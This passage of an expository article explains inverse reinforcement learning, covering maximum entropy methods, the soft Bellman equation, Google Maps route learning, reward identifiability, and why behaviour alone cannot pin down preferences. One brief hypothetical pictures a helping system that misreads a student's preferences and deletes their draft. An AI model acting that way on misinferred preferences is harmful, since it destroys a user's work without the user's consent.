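where τ stands for a path, a complete sequence of situations and actions. Entropy is zero when one path is certain and largest when all paths are equally likely. Of all the probability distributions that match the demonstrator's feature totals, the observer picks the one with the highest entropy. Any other choice would build in some regularity that the totals do not support.

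The exponential form follows from a short calculation. To maximise H(P) while matching the totals, attach a multiplier to each feature, collect the multipliers in a vector *w*, and write f(τ) for the feature totals of path τ. Setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives

−ln P(τ) − 1 + w · f(τ) − η = 0,

where the constant η ensures that the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranged, this is

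P(τ) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z,

with Z the sum of the numerators over all paths. The multipliers play the part of reward weights, w · f(τ) is the total reward of a path, and paths with higher rewards are exponentially more likely.

In principle, the observer can find the weights by repeating a simple step. It computes the feature totals that the current weights predict, subtracts them from the demonstrator's totals, and moves the weights slightly in the direction of the difference. If the demonstrator uses motorways more than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up. These steps also move the weights towards those that make the demonstrations most probable, so matching the feature totals and finding the best statistical fit are the same task. Ziebart and colleagues, in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, trained a model of route preferences on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers.

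The formula is sound when actions have predictable results, as turning left at a junction usually does. When chance is involved, weighting whole paths by their reward treats good luck as if the person had chosen it. Suppose an action leads to a reward of 4 or 0 with equal probability. Its average reward is 2, but the path formula values it at ln((e⁴ + 1)/2), or about 3.3, because it gives the lucky path much more weight. Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy, corrects this by randomizing only the person's choices and keeping the environment's probabilities fixed.

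### The softmax rule and the soft Bellman equation

In this corrected version, the demonstrator acts as if each choice earned a bonus for being unpredictable. In every situation they pick action probabilities q(a) to maximise

Σ_a q(a) Q(s, a) + σH(q),

where the noise scale σ sets the size of the bonus. The same calculation as before, with the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

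Q(s, a) − σ ln q(a) − σ − η = 0,

and therefore

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/σ).

This is the softmax rule. It has the form that Ramachandran and Amir assumed, with σ = 1/α. Putting these probabilities back into the expression that the person maximises gives the value of being in situation *s*:

V(s) = σ ln Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/σ).

The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted average of what comes next:

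Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Together these two lines are the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation, the basis of planning in Markov decision processes, has V(s) = max_a Q(s, a) instead of the logarithm. With *n* actions, the soft value is between 0 and σ ln *n* above that maximum. As σ approaches zero, the person becomes a perfect optimiser, and as it grows, their choices become closer to random.

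The person in this model, unlike the one in the earlier model, foresees their own future noise, because V includes it. To solve the equation, a computer starts with any values, puts them into the right-hand side to get new values, and repeats the process with those. Each round shrinks the error by at least the factor γ, so the values converge to a single solution.

The guarantee needs a discount factor below 1, which models of route choice often leave out. Suppose a network has no discounting, every junction offers two onward roads, and each step has a reward of −*c*. With each step, the number of possible paths doubles, while the weight of each path is multiplied by exp(−*c*/σ). If *c* is less than σ ln 2, about 0.69σ, the total weight of the paths grows with each step, and the model predicts that the driver will wander forever. The Google Maps researchers met this problem in practice when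 learned rewards came close to zero.

### Reading the traveller's record

With the softmax rule, the observer can turn the traveller's habits into numbers. Dividing the probability of the road by that of the ferry removes the denominator, and taking logarithms leaves

Q(road) − Q(ferry) = σ ln(0.8/0.2) = σ ln 4.

With σ = 1, the gap in value is about 1.39. If the observer fixes the road's reward at 3, the value of setting out for the ferry is 3 − 1.39 = 1.61. An observer who assumes the ferry always runs takes 1.61 as the reward for going by ferry and concludes that the traveller prefers the road.

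Each step uses an assumption that the record does not supply.

| Assumption | What it contributes | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller likes each option equally well every day | One reward for the road and one for the ferry | 1 |
| The record is long enough for 80 per cent to be the true probability | The ratio of 4 | 2 |
| The road's reward is 3 | The level of both rewards, since choices reveal only the gap | 2 |
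| The traveller follows the softmax rule | The logarithm | 3 |
| The noise scale is 1 | The size of the gap | 3 |
| The choice has no effect on later days | Each value depends only on that day's trip | 4 |
| The ferry always runs, and the traveller knows it | The step from the ferry's value to its reward | 4 |

Some of these assumptions matter less than they seem to. A longer record addresses the second assumption, since the standard error of the gap would be about 0.8 with ten trips in the same proportions and 0.08 with a thousand. If σ were 2, the gap would be 2.77 and the ferry's reward would be 0.23. If the road's reward were 10, the ferry's would be 8.61. The road has the higher reward in both cases, as it would under any behavioural model in which people choose the better option more often.

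Unlike the other rows, the last one affects the conclusion. The softmax rule recovers the value of setting out for the ferry, given what the traveller expects to find at the harbour. A traveller who expects cancellations would value setting out less than the crossing itself, so the reward for the crossing could be well above 1.61.

### The same formulas from unobserved tastes

Economists had derived the softmax rule and the soft Bellman equation much earlier, without any bonus for unpredictability. Their model assumes that a person always chooses the best action. The reward for an action is R(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a taste shock that the person knows but the researcher doesn't. For example, the traveller might have a heavy parcel to carry one morning and want to read on the way another morning. As Rawat and Rust recount, Daniel McFadden had developed the approach for single choices by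 1973, and Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987, in a study of when a bus company's maintenance manager replaced engines. The researcher knows each bus's mileage but can't hear its engine, as the manager can.

The formulas follow if the shocks are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. Set σ = 1 and, to keep the algebra short, leave out a constant that makes the average shock zero. The probability that the total value of action *i* is below *x* is then exp(−e^(−(x − Q_i))). Action *k* wins if its total is some number *x* and every other total is lower. Adding up over all values of *x* gives

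P(k) = ∫ e^(Q_k − x) exp(−S e^(−x)) dx, where S = Σ_i exp(Q_i).

Substituting u = e^(−x) turns the integral into exp(Q_k) ∫ exp(−Su) du from zero to infinity, which equals exp(Q_k)/S, the softmax rule. The probability that the best total lies below *x* is exp(−S e^(−x)). This is another Gumbel distribution, and its mean is ln S once the omitted constant is restored. That mean is the soft value V(s), so the soft Bellman equation also follows.

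Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two derivations lead to the same values, choice probabilities and distribution of recorded behaviour, so no amount of data on situations and actions could distinguish a person with private reasons from one who likes to be unpredictable. Rawat and Rust find it hard to believe that people like to be unpredictable, since it is unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy. They also mention a derivation by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, in which choices are random because finding out which option is better takes effort. That derivation covers a single choice, and extending it to sequences would require modelling how the person's beliefs develop.

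The choice between these interpretations can reverse a practical conclusion. Suppose the local council asks whether closing the ferry would hurt the traveller, who knows that it always runs. The traveller's reward is 1.61 for the ferry and 3 for the alternative. If the ferry days reflect private reasons, the ferry was the better option on each of those days. The traveller's average value is then ln(e³ + e^1.61), or 3.22, and closing the ferry lowers it to 3. If the ferry days are mistakes, as Boltzmann rationality is often taken to imply, the average is only 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.61, or 2.72, and closing the ferry raises it to 3. The difference of 0.50 between the two averages is the entropy of an 80:20 choice. An economist would interpret it as the traveller's average gain from reasons that the researcher can't see.

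So premise 3, that the observer knows how the demonstrator turns a reward function into actions, requires the observer to have a formula that fits the actions and to know what the noise in them is. An economist estimating the effect of a new tax and an engineer teaching a robot can run the same computation but disagree about whether to respect a person's less frequent choices or to correct them.

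The two fields have also shared computational shortcuts. Rust's original algorithm solves the soft Bellman equation again for every reward it tries. In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller noticed that a researcher can first estimate the choice probabilities from the data, then take log ratios, as in the traveller example, to get the gaps in value directly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) reports that a simpler procedure built from ordinary prediction tasks performs as well as or better than standard maximum entropy IRL.

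### Route preferences from Google Maps

For years, IRL was limited to small tasks because solving the decision problem again and again took so much computation. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023), the study of 110 million trips from the opening section, applied IRL at a much larger scale. It treated the world's roads as a decision process with about 200 million situations, one for each road segment, in which the actions are turns.

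Barnes and colleagues' algorithm combines several of the methods above. It models a driver who chooses by the softmax rule for the next H steps and then follows the single best route. With H = 0, the driver makes no mistakes and the method reduces to margin-based planning, a relative of Ng and Russell's approach. With H = 1 it becomes Bayesian IRL, and with H unlimited it becomes maximum entropy. With H = 10, the algorithm gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that this may be closer to how people plan, considering the next stretch in detail and the rest roughly.

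*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) reports a gain of 16 to 24 per cent in "route quality", meaning the relative improvement in how often the suggested route exactly matched the one a person travelled, not a judgement by travellers. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose by about 16 per cent, from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, it rose by 24 per cent, from 44.8 to 55.6 per cent, but only in the test cities, because worldwide data were unavailable. A route that differs by one side street counts as a complete miss. On a less strict measure, the overlap between the suggested and travelled routes, the worldwide improvement for driving was only about 4 per cent, from 69.1 to 72.1.

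These are still real gains. The baseline was well tuned, minimising travel time with hand-set penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The researchers separated training trips from test trips by date, so the model was predicting journeys that were not in its training data. One learned reward also served every destination, whereas a copied policy would have needed a separate set of choices for each. In that respect the reward carried over to new situations, which is an advantage claimed for IRL.

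The recovered reward may not represent what travellers prefer. Barnes and colleagues compared reward functions of different sizes in nine test cities. The parameter counts in the table are for the worldwide versions.

| Model for driving in the test cities | Parameters | Exact matches | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | – | 40.3% | 65.7% |
| Fastest route with hand-set penalties | – | 42.7% | 68.2% |
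| Learned weights on road features | 3,900 | 45.5% | 69.7% |
| Neural network on road features | 144,000 | 46.3% | 69.6% |
| Neural network plus one parameter for each road segment | 360 million | 50.3% | 70.9% |

Weights on general features such as distance, surface and road type could plausibly represent preferences, but they account for less than half of the gain in exact matches. Most of the rest comes from giving each road segment its own parameter. In Nottingham, one such parameter corrected an error in the map. Google's data marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was almost never closed. The old system therefore sent drivers on a long detour down a narrow street. Drivers used the gated road, so the model learned a large positive reward for that segment. In Spokane, the map showed a stretch as drivable although flexible posts blocked it, and the model learned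 a large negative reward for it.

The drivers in Nottingham presumably had no preference for the gate itself. They wanted a short trip and knew that the road was open. The observer was wrong about the road, so premise 4 failed, and the algorithm recorded the drivers' knowledge as a preference. A reward function with a free parameter for every segment can fit almost any error of this kind, so it can predict behavior well without accurately describing what people want.

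Google recorded the trips while people were using turn-by-turn navigation, so many drivers were choosing with a suggested route on the screen. A driver who follows the suggestion may prefer that route or may just trust the app. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that do not reflect users' true preferences, because they could not remove every noisy or poorly chosen trip. They also found that a reward trained in one region predicted routes less well in others, which they attribute to local preferences. Local map errors and road conditions would produce the same pattern.

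The accuracy also does not show which behavioural model is right. The three models that allow for noise make different assumptions about how drivers plan, but they predicted about equally well with the largest reward function. The model with a horizon of 10 matched 50.3 per cent of car trips in the test cities, maximum entropy 50.1 per cent and Bayesian IRL 49.9 per cent. The model without noise did clearly worse, at 46.8 per cent.

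Google showed that IRL can predict routes at a very large scale, which is most of what is needed to suggest routes on the same roads. The learned reward would be less reliable if conditions changed. If the owner of the gate in Nottingham started locking it, a planner designed to favor short trips could account for the closure as soon as the map was updated. A planner using the learned reward would keep recommending the gated road until the reward had been retrained on enough new trips.

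## Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

The traveller's record fixed the difference between the rewards for the road and the ferry but not the level of either, so the observer had to set the road's reward by hand. The level makes no difference when the traveller makes one unconnected choice a day. When each choice leads to others, the record leaves more than the level undetermined. This is a problem for premise 2, which requires the remaining candidates to agree wherever anyone will use them. Researchers call the question of whether unlimited data would leave only one candidate the problem of identification.

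To test premise 2 fairly, we can assume the other three hold. Suppose the demonstrator has a fixed reward function, follows the softmax rule with a noise scale of 1, and knows how the environment works. The observer knows all this and has watched long enough to know the exact probability of every action in every situation. If the observer were unsure how well the demonstrator chooses or what the demonstrator believes, that would only add more candidate reward functions.

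### What choices leave open

In a simple example, a person is always either at home or in a park, and at each step they can stay or walk to the other place. Each step has a reward of 1 in the park and 0 at home, whatever the person does, and γ is 0.9. The soft Bellman equation then gives a value of 12.41 for being at home and 13.41 for being in the park.

| Situation and action | Leads to | Reward | Value of the action | Probability |
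|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home, stay | Home | 0 | 11.17 | 29% |
| Home, walk | Park | 0 | 12.07 | 71% |
| Park, stay | Park | 1 | 13.07 | 71% |
| Park, walk | Home | 1 | 12.17 | 29% |

The observer sees where each action leads and how often the person takes it, but not the rewards or the values. As with the road and the ferry, the log ratio of the probabilities of two actions in the same situation gives the gap in value between them. That gap is 0.9 both at home and in the park. But the person never has to choose between an action at home and an action in the park, so the observer cannot tell from the record that the values in the park are higher.

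This leaves room for other rewards. Choose any function *h* that gives a number to each situation, and subtract h(s) from the value of every action in *s*. The gaps stay the same, so the behaviour does too, and the value of being in *s* also falls by h(s). Solving the soft Bellman equation for the reward that would produce these new values gives

R′(s, a) = [Q(s, a) − h(s)] − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [V(s′) − h(s′)]

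= R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s).

Researchers call this change potential shaping. In the park example, let *h* be 0 at home and 10 in the park. The new reward is 9 for walking from home to the park, −9 for walking back, and 0 for staying in either place. A person with this reward loves the walk out, hates the walk home and has no interest in the park itself. Being at home is now worth 12.41 and being in the park 3.41. At home, staying is worth 0.9 × 12.41 = 11.17 and walking to the park is worth 9 + 0.9 × 3.41 = 12.07. In the park, staying is worth 3.07 and walking home 2.17. The two options still differ by 0.9 in each place, so this person behaves exactly like the one who loves the park.

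Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that every reward that produces the same softmax policy in the same environment belongs to this family. They also show that one number per situation remains undetermined, however long the observer watches. With *n* situations and *k* actions, a reward function consists of *nk* numbers, but the policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. Kang traces the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved a version of it in 2002.

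A perfect optimiser reveals even less, because the size of a gap shows only in how often a person takes the worse action. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe all the rewards under which a given set of actions is optimal. In the notation used here, they are

R(s, a) = v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − d(s, a),

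where *v* is any function of the situation, and *d* is zero for the optimal actions and any positive number for the others. If the person in the park example always walked to the park and never left, the observer could choose *v* for both places and *d* for both of the actions not taken. That makes four free numbers for four unknown rewards, and the behaviour requires only that two of them be positive.

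This freedom does little harm in the original environment. At each step, potential shaping adds γh of the next situation and subtracts h of the present one. In the discounted sum, each addition cancels the next step's subtraction, leaving only −h(s₀), which is the same for every policy that starts in s₀. Any two policies therefore differ in value by the same amount under the original and shaped rewards, so a planner can use either.

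The two rewards differ on which starting point is better for the person. Under the first, they are better off in the park than at home, by 13.41 to 12.41, while under the second they are better off at home, by 12.41 to 3.41. An observer with unlimited data could therefore predict everything this person will do and still not know whether a lift from home to the park would leave them better off.

### A reward that explains nothing

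One reward in the family can be computed without knowing the person's aims. If *h* is the value function V, the formula becomes R′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which under the softmax rule equals ln π(a | s), the logarithm of the policy. In the park example, this reward is −0.34 for the actions the person takes 71 per cent of the time and −1.24 for the others. A softmax planner with this reward reproduces the behaviour exactly, but the reward only records how often the person took each action.

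Under the log-policy reward, every situation has a value of zero. Someone with this reward has no reason to look ahead, since no situation is better to be in than any other. The person in the example walks to the park for what comes afterwards, but someone with the log-policy reward would take the same walk for its own sake.

An IRL method with no restrictions on the reward may therefore only copy the expert's behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when the candidate rewards are logarithms of policies, a standard form of IRL is equivalent to behavioural cloning. Kang finds that a log-policy also appears in adversarial IRL, the method behind the experiment with the disabled robot ant, which trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from the learner's. If training succeeds completely and each action has only one possible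 result, the classifier's score is the log-policy. Extracting a reward from that score takes a separate argument, which also requires that the reward depend only on the situation and that the situations be sufficiently connected.

### When the environment changes

Now suppose that someone locks the park gate facing the person's home, so that trying to walk to the park leads back home. A free bus also starts to pick up anyone who stays at home and take them to the park. Nothing changes for a person already in the park. The table shows three rewards that fit the old behaviour perfectly, and what a planner that always picks the best action would do at home under each one.

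| | Loves the park | Loves the walk there | Log-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, stay | 0 | 0 | −1.24 |
| Home, walk | 0 | 9 | −0.34 |
| Park, stay | 1 | 0 | −0.34 |
| Park, walk | 1 | −9 | −1.24 |
| Best action at home after the change | Wait for the bus | Walk to the locked gate | Walk to the locked gate |

If the person really loves the park, the first plan is worth 9 to them, which is the discounted sum of a reward of 1 at every step starting with the next one. The other two plans are worth nothing because they send the planner to the locked gate and back for ever. The observer had all the possible data and made no statistical error.

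The advice is wrong because of the 9 for walking. That number is γh(park), and it was assigned to walking only because walking used to lead to the park. If the observer recalculated the shaping term with the new transition function, the 9 would move to the bus, and the advice would be right again. Ng and Russell, with Daishi Harada, showed in 1999 that a shaping term based on the situation actually reached leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. But the observer has learned only a number for each situation and action, and can't tell which part of that number came from the old transition function.

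Letting the reward depend on the next situation does not solve this. If an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 101 and −99, so both pairs produce the same behaviour. If the probabilities change to 60 and 40 per cent, the first pair still averages 1 but the second averages 21. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats. Whatever average values we choose for the actions whose consequences have changed, some reward produces those values and is indistinguishable from the true reward in the old environment. So a reward learned in even a slightly inaccurate simulator could in principle be useless outside it. The result concerns which rewards the data rule out, and a particular algorithm may happen to settle on a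 better one. It also depends on allowing rewards for outcomes. When the reward depends only on the situation and action, fewer rewards fit the behaviour, but some of them would still send a planner to a locked gate.

### Supplying the missing numbers

The simplest remedy is to fix the reward of one action in every situation. Economists call this the anchor action. In Rust's study of bus engines, the anchor is engine replacement, whose cost is part of the model from the start. Kang gives a three-step procedure, shown below for an observer who anchors "stay" at 0 in both places.

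1. The log ratios give the gap in value between each action and the anchor, here 0.9 in both places.
2. The soft Bellman equation for the anchor becomes V(s) = γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, anchor) V(s′) − ln π(anchor | s), which contains only one unknown function. At home, V = 0.9V + 1.24, so V = 12.41. In the park, V = 0.9V + 0.34, so V = 3.41.
3. Subtracting the discounted future value from the value of each action gives its reward. For walking from home, that is 12.07 − 0.9 × 3.41 = 9, and for walking back it is 2.17 − 0.9 × 12.41 = −9.

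Here the procedure returns the wrong reward, that of the person who loves the walk, because the anchor sets the value of staying in the park to 0 when it is really 1. Kang calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction", because any softmax behaviour can be represented by some reward with that anchor. That is right for describing behaviour where it was observed. For predictions about the locked gate, however, the anchor is a factual claim about what the person gets from sitting in the park, and choices in the old environment cannot test it. A researcher can look up the price of an engine, but would usually have to ask someone whether they enjoy sitting in a park.

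Another remedy is to restrict the form of the reward by assuming that it depends only on where the person is. Staying at home and walking from home must then have the same reward, which requires the park to be worth exactly 1 more than home in total value. The observer can then recover the true reward, up to a constant, from the original environment alone. Cao and colleagues give the exact conditions under which this works. Unlike the anchor, this assumption can be partly tested. In this example, it implies that the person chooses the park equally often from both places. If they walked there from home 71 per cent of the time but stayed there 90 per cent of the time, no reward of this form would fit. But the assumption excludes anyone who likes or dislikes walking, and most people care about effort to some degree.

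Requiring the reward to be built from a few known features is a milder restriction. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests this restriction in a model of a firm that decides each year how much to invest. Observing the firm in two environments leaves much of an unrestricted reward undetermined. But if the observer knows that the reward is a weighted combination of sales, existing capital and new investment, the same data determine all three weights exactly.

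When nobody knows the features, an observer can still prefer simple explanations. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies rewards that may change over time, and looks for the one that fits the behaviour with the fewest changes or the fewest features. Its introductory example is someone who moves from location A to location B, and who may like B or dislike A. A preference for simplicity gives an answer in many such cases, and that answer is easier to interpret than the alternatives. However, the demonstrations do not show whether people's preferences are simple in the same way.

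### Watching the same person in two environments

An observer can infer the missing numbers from behaviour alone by watching the same person in different surroundings. After the gate closes and the bus starts, the person who loves the park waits at home 71 per cent of the time, while the person who loves the walk would almost never wait. A single day in the new environment might be enough to tell them apart.

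Cao and colleagues turn this into a theorem. In each environment, the reward equals the log-policy plus terms that depend on the unknown value function:

R(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The reward is the same in both environments, so the two versions of the right-hand side must be equal for every situation and action. In the park example, the person behaves the same way in the park before and after the change, and this forces the two value functions to be the same. For staying at home, the equation then reads

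−1.24 + V(home) − 0.9 V(home) = −0.34 + V(home) − 0.9 V(park).

So V(park) is 1 more than V(home). Putting this back into the formula gives a reward that is 1 higher in the park than at home, whatever the person does. Only a constant remains unknown, and adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change behaviour in problems of this kind.

The theorem requires the two environments to differ enough, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a check for this that a computer can run. The equations for all situations and actions form a matrix with 2*n* columns, one for each unknown value. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix's rank, the number of linearly independent columns, is 2*n* − 1. Two versions of a 100-cell grid passed the check when a random move replaced the intended one 20 per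 cent of the time in one version and 40 per cent in the other.

With limited data, meeting the rank condition is not enough to identify the reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two situations, of which the demonstrators like only one. In the first environment, actions have no effect on what happens next. In the second, one action in one situation has a very slight effect. The rank condition holds however slight the effect is, so knowing the demonstrators' exact policies would reveal the reward. But a reward with the opposite sign fits the first demonstrator perfectly and the second almost perfectly, because people whose actions hardly matter choose almost at random, regardless of their preferences. In a third environment, where the person can choose whether to leave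 the good situation, the reversed reward favours leaving. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different the environments are, based on the angles between the sets of reward changes that leave behaviour in each environment unchanged. They also show that a reward learned from a single demonstrator carries over to small enough changes in the environment.

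Demonstrations cannot reveal some parts of a reward function, no matter how many environments they cover. The work on multiple experts proves this for variables that change by themselves, such as the weather or the stock market. A person's choices cannot reveal how much they like sunshine if nothing they do affects how much of it they get.

An observer who can choose the environments in which an expert acts can learn the reward from fewer demonstrations. In the method that Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) propose in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the observer first watches the expert in each available environment, then repeatedly picks the one that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In their experiments, the method needed as few as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed to learn a reward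 that transferred equally well. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows the noise scale, although a wrong noise scale adds only a proportionate error.

This method suits a robotics laboratory, where changing the friction of an object takes a skilled operator less than an hour. It is harder to imagine using it to learn preferences about careers or medical care, because nobody can rearrange a person's circumstances to see what they do. The method also depends heavily on premise 4, because someone who has not heard about the bus will keep walking to the gate as if they enjoyed the walk.

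### Acting without knowing which reward is right

If none of these remedies is available, the observer can keep the whole set of rewards that fit, called the feasible set, and consider all of them when deciding what to do. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing methods into three groups. Many methods pick an arbitrary reward from the set and depend on luck for a good result. Cautious methods choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, which can be too conservative and hard to compute. The remaining methods minimise the average loss over the set.

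The value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average value over many reward functions equals its value under the average reward function. A planner can therefore use the centre of the feasible set, meaning the average of the reward functions in it, as if it were the true reward. But the feasible set is infinite, and its centre depends on where the observer cuts it off. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method can use a prior that treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, but Lazzati and Metelli show that this prior still makes some policies more likely than others before the observer has seen any behaviour. They propose a boundary that treats all policies alike and derive a formula for the resulting centre.

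Being neutral between policies is reasonable for someone who knows nothing else, but it does not make the centre correct. In the park example, the equal average of the first two rewards is 4.5 for walking from home and 0.5 for staying in the park, and a planner using it would still walk to the locked gate. The set is more informative than its centre here because it shows that the candidate rewards conflict and that someone should check before acting.

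No check is necessary when every reward that fits the old behaviour also leads to optimal behaviour in the new environment. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that this happens exactly when watching a demonstrator in the new environment would reveal nothing further about the reward. In a grid where wind pushed the walker about, the reward could not be identified, but four demonstrators in different winds were enough to plan correctly for other winds. In the investment model, two environments with low volatility were enough to predict the firm's choices when volatility was more than ten times as high, although the unrestricted reward remained unidentified.

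If an option disappears and the others still lead where they did before, rewards that differ by potential shaping still do so, and therefore predict the same new behaviour. They also predict the same behaviour when a new toll applies to some actions, provided the observer knows how much the toll matters to the person compared with the other rewards. Premise 2 is therefore strong enough for forecasts about closures and charges, as long as the rest of the environment stays the same. It is weakest for changes that alter where an action leads, such as a new bridge or bus route, and for judging which situation a person would rather be in.

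## Demonstrators who do not act optimally

The preferences an observer infers from someone's behavior depend heavily on how the observer thinks people choose. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes good planning has to conclude that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines they then miss. An observer who attributes the lateness to random noise can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer who decides that the student overvalues short-term rewards may infer that they enjoy long nights of writing, and a system designed to help might then delete the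 draft so that the student could write it again.

Most people would say that the student misjudged how long the paper would take. That conclusion relies on premise 3, which requires the observer to know how a demonstrator turns a reward function into actions. The traveller and park examples assumed the softmax rule. Without such a rule, the observer cannot infer anything about the reward from behaviour alone.

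### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function R and a planner *p*. The planner is a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill and biases. (It is the function *f* from the four-premise argument, with the environment held fixed.) The observer sees a policy π and looks for a compatible pair, a planner and a reward with p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the policy and the environment perfectly, to set statistical problems aside.

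Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner *p* satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let *p* be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. So if any planner is allowed, no behaviour rules out any reward function.

Suppose the person in the park example always walks from home to the park and then stays there. The table shows five compatible pairs.

| Planner | Reward | The person, on this account |
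|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead and picks the best plan | 1 in the park, 0 at home | Loves the park and knows how to get there |
| Returns this policy for any reward | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing and acts from habit |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the person takes, 0 for the others | Enjoys every step for its own sake |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the person takes, 0 for the others | Dislikes every step and always does what they dislike most |
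| Looks ahead and picks the worst plan | −1 in the park, 0 at home | Hates the park and plans perfectly to end up there |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three pairs degenerate, because anyone who knows the policy can write them down without learning anything about the person. The last pair is the first with both parts negated. For any planner *p*, define −p as the planner that treats each reward as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the negated pair is compatible with π whenever the original is.

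Watching the person in a second environment doesn't help here, although it did help to separate someone who loves the park from someone who loves the walk. If the first pair correctly predicts what the person will do after the gate closes, the last pair does too, because the two negations cancel in every environment.

### How much the observer could lose

An observer who can't tell which reward is right might look for a compromise policy that does tolerably well under all of them. No such policy exists if every reward remains possible. The regret of a policy is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for a given reward, Reg(π, R) = V*_R − V^π_R. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a bound for systems that receive a distorted version of their true reward, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to IRL:

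max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R).

For any policy the observer follows, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss of any policy under any reward.

The proof is short when the possible rewards include the negative of each one. Let R be the reward for which the best and worst policies differ most, with values M and m. If the observer's policy has value v under R, it loses M − v. Under −R, the best attainable value is −m and the observer's policy has value −v, so it loses v − m. The two losses add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of that or more. No policy can lose more than M − m under any reward, because R has the widest gap.

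*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a simple example with two situations. The true reward favours being in one of them, but the observer doesn't know which. Without discounting, the safest policy is to alternate between the two, which loses half the attainable reward whichever one the reward favours.

This is a worst-case result. An observer who thinks there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the person hates the park can take them there with little risk. But the person's behaviour fits both rewards equally well, so the observer's confidence must come from something other than that behaviour.

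### Why a preference for simple explanations is not enough

The pairs at the bottom of the table look contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler explanations to contrived ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. They find that simplicity does not single out the true pair, for the following reasons.

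1. A program for any compatible pair becomes a program for the policy if we add the instruction "apply the planner to the reward". So K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁, where c₁ is the length of that instruction.
2. A program for the policy becomes a program for a degenerate pair if we add a short instruction such as "return this policy for any reward, and set the reward to zero". So the complexity of that pair is at most K(π) + c₂.
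3. Together, these make the degenerate pair at most c₁ + c₂ more complex than any compatible pair, including the true one.
4. A program for the true pair becomes a program for the negated pair if we add two minus signs, so these two are about equally complex.

These steps are theorems if the programming language can express the added instructions briefly. The condition is needed because a program's length depends on the language. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair is written "0" and every other pair takes a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by calling a language reasonable only if the added instructions add at most a small length *c* to the program. Ordinary programming languages qualify, since finding the action with the highest reward takes only a short loop. But how small *c* must be is a matter of intuition, and researchers have no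 agreed definition of a reasonable language.

Even a small difference in length could affect the result, because in the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. If the minus signs added ten bits, the true pair would be 1,024 times as probable as its negation. But this advantage would come from the notation. In a language whose built-in planner minimises a loss instead of maximising a reward, the negated planner might be shorter.

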